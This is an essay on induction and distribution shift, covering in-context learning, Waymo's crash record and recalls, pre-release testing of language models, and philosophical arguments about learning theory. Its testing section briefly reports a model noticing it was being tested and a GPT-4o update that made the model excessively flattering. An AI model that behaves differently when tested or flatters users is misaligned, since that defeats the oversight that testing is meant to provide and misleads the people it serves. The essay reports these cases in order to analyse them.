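A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, such as classifying a new email after being shown ten marked as spam or genuine. Some researchers have proposed that the model performs approximate Bayesian inference with a distribution μ over possible rules. De Finetti's theorem would supply that μ if the model's predictions were exchangeable, but Jayasekera, Si and colleagues note in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) that they are often not exchangeable.

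The order of examples in a prompt can have a large effect on accuracy. In 2021 Tony Zhao and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 four labelled sentences from film reviews and asked it to classify others. Reordering the examples could move its accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 percent, partly because the model tended to repeat labels from the end of the prompt. That model is long obsolete, but four years later Jayasekera and colleagues still had to correct for order, which they did by shuffling the examples several times and averaging the predictions.

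Averaging over every order of the earlier examples would make a prediction independent of their order, but that is not enough for exchangeability. Suppose a predictor gives white a probability of 0.5 for the first pebble, 0.9 after one white pebble and 0.3 after one black. Averaging doesn't change these predictions, because a single earlier pebble has only one order. Exchangeability requires white then black to be as probable as black then white, but the first sequence has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the second has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

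Jayasekera and colleagues therefore use a second condition, that the prediction must stay the same after imagining further examples and averaging over their possible labels. The pebble predictor fails this condition because its prediction averages 0.6 after an imagined first pebble, instead of staying at 0.5. The researchers enforce the condition only approximately, by choosing imagined examples that barely change the prediction.

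Sensitivity to order is useful when the examples are in order of date and the world is changing, because recent examples should then count for more. But if a user lists the examples in an arbitrary order, the prediction depends on that arbitrary choice. Each order also counts as a separate predictor in testing. Four examples have 24 possible orders. If a developer tries them all on 500 labelled cases and keeps the best, the margin of error is 9.2 percentage points at 99 percent confidence, compared with 7.3 for an order fixed in advance.

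### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about 180 crashes that injured someone. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance.

| Area | Miles, in millions | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Reduction |
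|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Chance cannot explain a difference of this size, because random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes would move the overall reduction only between about 79 and 85 percent. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The reduction was 68 percent for all crashes serious enough to report to the police. In Austin, the rate of these crashes was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

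The 82 percent reduction is an average over a particular mix of places. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers, and without it the reduction would be 73 percent. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo operated in 13 areas by November 2026. The comparison covers five areas, none of which has much snow.

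On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

The ban is consistent with the record. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. It also counts crashes, whereas the regulator was concerned with cars entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 such entries between 1 October and 9 November. None led to a collision, so they would not have appeared even in a freeway crash record. But 11 entries are too few to show that such entries are safe. Even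 if they were independent, they would be compatible at 95 percent confidence with a collision in up to 24 percent of entries, and several cars entered the same closure, which makes independence doubtful.

Freeway closures are best understood as an unfamiliar kind of case. A line of cones still means what it always did, so the relation between features and correct behaviour has not changed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes 13 earlier entries. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps, and on one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. By 29 June every driverless car had an update meant to fix this, but the entries in October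 and November show that it did not cover every closure.

A different failure, involving school buses, followed a change in the software rather than in the roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release of 20 August 2025 altered how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some Waymo cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software had calculated that they were blocking a vehicle with priority. Waymo had not seen this behaviour under earlier releases.

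Waymo replaced the software in November 2025. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, because most of the reported violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The update changed the predictor h, while P(x) and P(y | x) stayed the same. Hoeffding's inequality applies to one fixed predictor, so a long record with one version of the software does not bound the risk of the next.

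Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, makes a similar point about Waymo's whole record, part of which comes from software the company no longer uses. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool versions, and that splitting the miles would leave too few for firm conclusions. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new release would indeed need about 14 million miles without one to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it does better. Waymo issued the release that had the school-bus fault and began replacing it 11 weeks later.

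Waymo's safety record is strong evidence that its cars, as they were up to June 2026, injured fewer people on surface streets in five areas than human drivers would have. Applying that record to a new release assumes that Waymo's pre-release tests catch any serious new fault, but they did not catch the one involving school buses.

### Tests before release

Developers of language models test each version before release. Suppose that 10,000 test conversations contain no serious failure. If later conversations come from the same distribution, the rate of serious failures is below 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence, which still allows up to about 30,000 serious failures in 100 million conversations. The test alone puts no limit on the failure rate if later conversations come from a different distribution.

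Developers have reported differences between how their systems perform in tests and in use. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where the effects of safety training could weaken. If the tests consist mostly of short conversations, long ones are a new kind of case, and developers can add them to the tests once they know about the problem.

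A model that behaves differently because it is being tested is harder to correct for. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it reported that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from one automated test. If every test conversation contains some sign that it is a test and no real conversation does, then real use is missing from the test data, just as the old patients were missing from the hospital's training data, and more test conversations of the same kind would not help correct for the difference.

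A gradual release avoids this problem because its sample comes from actual use. But rare failures take a long time to appear. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a developer needs about 300,000 conversations.

The developer must also measure the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. Most of the tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. The trial drew its cases from real use, but users' approval was a poor measure of excessive flattery.

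## Whether learning theory answers Leibniz

Hospitals and software developers can measure how well a predictor copes with past changes. Philosophers have asked whether learning theory gives any reason to trust the predictor before the next change. In 2009 the journal *Abstracta* published a symposium on *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), a book by the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni. The book applies the theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. Shafer's contribution to the symposium quoted Leibniz's letter to Bernoulli against the book.

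### The argument over *Reliable Reasoning*

Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, ask how likely a method of inference is to reach correct conclusions. Some philosophers hold that people can justify their methods only by adjusting methods and beliefs until they fit together, but Harman and Kulkarni object that the results are fragile. Their main evidence is the VC theorem, which lets a learner calculate beforehand how many past cases are enough to find, with high probability, a rule close to the best in a class of finite VC dimension, whatever the distribution. They see this as part of what anyone can show a priori about induction.

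The theorem holds for any distribution, provided that old and new cases both come from it. Shafer doubts that many applications meet this condition, or even the weaker condition of exchangeability. The data sets that researchers use to compare methods generally fail tests of exchangeability, so researchers routinely shuffle them before applying methods that assume it. Shuffling doesn't solve the problem for forecasting, because future cases aren't yet available to mix with past ones.

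Shafer also argues that the theorem does not explain why the methods work, because its bounds are interesting only with "cosmic sample sizes". The leading method at the time was the support vector machine, which separates two classes of cases using a measure of similarity between cases. Shafer credits its success to well-chosen features and to a stable relation between features and label, which can hold even when the features' frequencies change.

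In *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, Harman and Kulkarni (2009) answer that some real problems, such as reading handwritten zip codes, fit learning theory. They add that the theory works well enough when conditions change slowly, and that much of it extends to other processes, notably mixing ones. They agree that the choice of features is crucial, and they deny having offered a complete theory of induction.

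The zip-code example is weaker than it seems, because Vovk's betting test gave overwhelming evidence against exchangeability in a standard collection of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. Classifiers still recognize such digits well. This fits Shafer's explanation, since a seven at the end of the collection still looks like a seven.

The point about slow change is correct, and later theorems on drift quantify how much such change reduces accuracy. But Leibniz asked why anyone should expect change to be slow. The extension to mixing does not answer him, because theorems about mixing usually let cases depend on one another but still assume that their source stays the same. Shafer's own explanation also needs a premise about the future, since a familiar set of symptoms may start to lead to a new outcome. Harman and Kulkarni can therefore claim a priori only that the method will probably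 do well if the cases keep coming from one distribution.

### The traveller and the laundry

Strevens finds learning theory both too pessimistic and too daring. It is too pessimistic because it favours methods that work in every possible world, even if they learn slowly in most of them. One such method is the nearest-neighbour rule, and a science that relied on it would have no laws, only an enormous and growing data bank.

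Learning theory is daring in that it justifies methods but not the beliefs they produce. A traveller boarding an aircraft wants to hear that there is good reason to believe the aerodynamic theory behind its design. According to Strevens, a learning theorist can say only that the theory came from a method that will eventually reach the truth.

Harman and Kulkarni answer the charge of pessimism by arguing that one can prove worst-case theorems without preferring worst-case methods, and that a learner may have reason to assume more about the distribution. They reply to the second charge that a method does support particular conclusions, because the data and the features of a new case together support the label that the chosen rule gives that case.

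Strevens overstates the second charge, and the book may have led him to do so. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008), in a review also titled *Reliable Reasoning*, complain that Harman and Kulkarni credit Vapnik's method for balancing fit against VC dimension only with convergence in the long run. Vapnik had proved a bound on the risk for every sample size, so a learning theorist can give the traveller a bound for the present sample as well as a long-run guarantee.

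But this number is not quite an answer to the traveller's question. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that the guarantee applies before anyone has drawn the sample, so we need a further step to conclude that a particular rule with a low observed error probably has a low risk. Bernoulli's inference from an observed share to an unknown ratio lacked the same step, and Harman and Kulkarni's reply does not supply it.

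Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's other main complaint is closer to Leibniz's objection. A learner could predict lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes, but the rule would fail if the government made everyone wash their clothes. Suppose that 20 percent of people smoke, that 90 percent of smokers and no one else have stained clothes, and that 15 percent of smokers and 1 percent of non-smokers get lung cancer. The cancer rate among people with clean clothes is then 1.3 percent. Once everyone's clothes are clean, the rule predicts that rate for the whole population, but the true rate is still 3.8 percent.

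Neither slow change nor mixing covers this case, in which people change the distribution by acting on what they have learned. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson recommend inferring causes instead, since a theory in which smoking causes both the stains and the cancer would predict that washing clothes has no effect on the cancer. They admit that in some standard problems, the known methods for finding causes converge on the truth but no method can guarantee how soon.

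### Hume's question and Leibniz's

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume published a more radical doubt. Norton recounts in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that Hume divided reasoning into two kinds, one about relations of ideas, as in mathematics, and the other about matters of fact. Mathematics cannot show that the future will resemble the past, because we can imagine without contradiction that it won't. Experience cannot show it either, because an argument from experience already assumes it.

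Answering Leibniz would take less than answering Hume, who questioned whether we can justify expecting any regularity at all. Leibniz accepted that nature has regular patterns and doubted only that they last, so someone answering him would have to justify a limit on how far or how fast things change.

Learning theory assumes what Hume questioned, that the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg describes the i.i.d. assumption as already a kind of "uniformity of nature" assumption. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky argue that people who deploy a tested model infer that new cases will resemble the test cases, and that they cannot use learning theory to justify this inference without arguing in a circle.

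Spelda and Stritecky turn instead to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who gives up on showing that induction is reliable and argues that one form of it is optimal. Schurz's method averages the predictions of all available methods, with exponential weights based on their past success. With m methods and n rounds, its success rate falls short of the best method's by at most

1.78 × √(ln m / n).

For 100 methods and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 3.8 percentage points. It holds for any sequence of events, so it does not assume that the future resembles the past, which is the assumption Hume questioned. But it only limits how much worse the learner does than the best available method, which may itself be poor. It also requires a record of each method's successes, which nobody has for, say, reconstructions of astronomical objects too distant to check.

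### Green, grue and the argument from curves

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave Leibniz's argument about curves a new form in 1955. Suppose that all emeralds observed before some time t have been green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if someone observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald observed before t is therefore both green and grue, so the same observations support the prediction that emeralds first observed after t will be blue.

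Corfield explains in *Projection and Projectability* why "grue" isn't necessarily more complicated than "green", even though its definition mentions a time. If "bleen" means blue before t and green afterwards, then "green" means grue before t and bleen afterwards, so each pair of words is equally complicated when defined in terms of the other.

The law that white has probability 3/5 for the first 25,550 draws and 1/2 afterwards has the same structure as "grue", and no limit on VC dimension excludes such laws. Sterkenburg defends preferring simple hypothesis classes because doing so provides guarantees, without assuming that the truth is simple. That defence improves on Bernoulli's faith in simple curves, but it gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

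Goodman himself answered that people have successfully used "green" in past predictions, so the word has become entrenched. Leibniz could object that this success is just one more past record. Corfield thinks background knowledge matters more than entrenchment. Leaves are green in May, June and July, but nobody expects them to be green in November, although "green" is just as entrenched for leaves as for emeralds.

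### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, count all the possible continuations. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty (T) or not (N), given only the earlier days. For n days there are 2ⁿ possible histories. Whatever method the person uses, the number of histories in which it makes exactly k errors is

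n! / (k! (n − k)!).

The proof starts by marking each guess as right or wrong. Anyone who knows the method and the marks can reconstruct the history, because the first guess and its mark give the first outcome, which determines the second guess, and so on. Each pattern of marks therefore belongs to exactly one history, and the formula gives the number of patterns with k errors.

The table compares two methods over three days. Both predict "tasty" on the first day. After that, one predicts that each day will be like the day before, and the other predicts that it will differ.

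| History | Errors if guessing the same | Errors if guessing the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories and three errors in one history. Averaged over all histories, every method is wrong half the time. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

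That conclusion depends on giving every history the same weight, which is itself an assumption about the world. In de Finetti's terms, equal weighting puts all the weight of μ on p = 1/2, as would someone certain that the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin. That person is more than 99 percent sure that between 45 and 55 percent of the next 1,000 breakfasts will be tasty, while someone who starts from the rule of succession gives this a probability of about 10 percent.

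If every possible sequence of outcomes gets equal weight, past cases are no evidence about future ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years and is still as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe this equal weighting as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

No method that uses only data can succeed in every world, so each method must favour some possibilities over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that many standard algorithms take a class of rules as input alongside the data, and that for a given class, theorems can still show that minimising the observed error is better than maximising it. These theorems do not settle which class to use. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) criticises learning theory for leaving this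 choice to human designers without guidance.

### Is coherent judgement enough?

De Finetti would have rejected the demand for a justification. In his view, people need only keep their degrees of belief consistent, or "coherent", and if they judge a series exchangeable, coherence will usually lead them to learn from it. This position makes no uncheckable claims about the world. It also leaves room for Leibniz's doubt. Corfield suggests that de Finetti could treat the training data and deployment cases as separately but not jointly exchangeable, which is a form of partial exchangeability.

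Coherence permits almost any opinion. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, considers a chemist who wonders whether all samples of a new salt crystallise in the same form. If the chemist treats the samples as independent, each with probability 1/2 of having that form, the general law has probability 0 and no evidence can raise it. If the chemist gives the law any positive probability, enough confirming samples make it nearly certain that the next million will conform. The same reasoning applies to the law that all samples are in Paris. Norton calls assuming independence dogmatic scepticism and giving the law positive probability unreasonable credulity, and sees no alternative.

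There is an answer to Leibniz for predictions about single cases. Under the rule of succession, the general law that every case conforms has probability 0, yet after 999 confirming samples the next one conforms with probability 1,000/1,001. The probability that the next million all conform is only about 0.1 percent. But coherence does not favour this opinion over others. An insurer who expects death rates to stay the same and one who expects a new disease next year can both be coherent, so de Finetti's position makes Leibniz's doubt precise but cannot settle it.

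### Norton's local facts

Norton denies that there are any universal rules of induction and holds that an inference is good if facts about its subject support it. Marie Curie had prepared only a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride when she reported in 1903 that its crystals look exactly like those of barium chloride, and other scientists accepted this as true of the substance in general. The size of the sample cannot explain their confidence, because every sample might also have been in Paris, and nobody would have concluded that all radium chloride is there. Norton attributes their confidence to a century of crystallography, which had established that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form.

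This describes well how informed people extrapolate, and it turns a general doubt into questions that someone can investigate. Past snowy winters support a forecast of more snow only where the climate is stable. Whether an old mortality table still applies depends on how much sanitation, medicine and circulating infections have changed.

The main objection is a regress. The philosophers John Worrall and Thomas Kelly point out that the supporting facts are general, so they need inductive support of their own, yet inquiry must begin with particular observations. Norton answers that scientists can adopt a general hypothesis provisionally and look for support later. In a mature science, results support one another in a dense network and do not rest on ever more general principles.

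The answer makes it plausible that science needs no first principle of uniformity, but all the observations in the network still come from the past. Norton could reply that nothing in physics singles out tomorrow as a day when crystals might change. That is convincing for crystals, but biology gives reasons to expect new diseases, so Norton's theory supports both Curie's inference and Leibniz's doubt about mortality tables. The theory gives limited help in advance, because on Norton's account an inference is good if the supporting fact is true, whether or not anyone knows it, and an insurer may find out only afterwards.

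### Risk, uncertainty and finite populations

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. In Shafer's summary, an insurance company faces risk because it can count on the law of large numbers, whereas a businessman faces uncertainty because he doesn't have many repeated chances under constant conditions. Learning theory's guarantees for i.i.d. data concern risk in Knight's sense, which is different from the risk of a predictor. Leibniz's objection implies that risk can turn into uncertainty, as it does for an insurer when a new disease arrives.

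Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, argue that there are no true data-generating distributions. They accept the idea of a true distribution as a useful idealisation for gambling devices but think it misleads in social settings. Suppose only three among millions of borrowers share a favourable profile, and two of them defaulted. Few people would say the true probability of default for this profile is 2/3. The figure could change completely if the records covered 20 years instead of 10, and nothing in the data determines which period is right.

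Learning theory can do without such a distribution. Höltgen and Williamson consider a finite population of l past cases and k later ones, with k at least as large as l, and a class of rules with VC dimension h. They count all the ways of choosing which l cases come first. The proportion in which some rule's error rates on the two groups differ by more than ε is less than

9 × [(2l)ʰ / h!] × exp(−ε²l/4),

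provided that l is greater than 2/ε. For spam filters with a single threshold, h is 1. With 30,000 past messages and at least as many later ones, the error rates differ by more than five percentage points in fewer than 0.4 percent of the possible divisions.

The approach also shows how much a biased selection matters. A formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng gives the gap between a predictor's average error on l observed cases and its average error on the whole population of N as

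|ρ| × √((N − l)/l) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and ρ is the correlation between a case's error and whether the case is in the sample. Suppose a predictor errs on 10 percent of a million patients, and a hospital has records of 10,000 of them. A correlation of only 0.01 shifts the observed error rate by three percentage points, which is the typical error of a random sample of about 100 patients. The hospital cannot calculate the correlation from the 10,000 records alone.

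The theorem's weakness is that it counts possible divisions of the cases, when only one, the division by date, actually occurs. If a new disease appears just after the last past case, all of a rule's errors may fall among the later cases, even if few possible divisions would put them there. Höltgen and Williamson note that the count becomes a probability only if every division is equally likely, which is a form of exchangeability. So although their theorem needs no distribution, anyone who uses it to predict must still assume that the division between past and future is typical.
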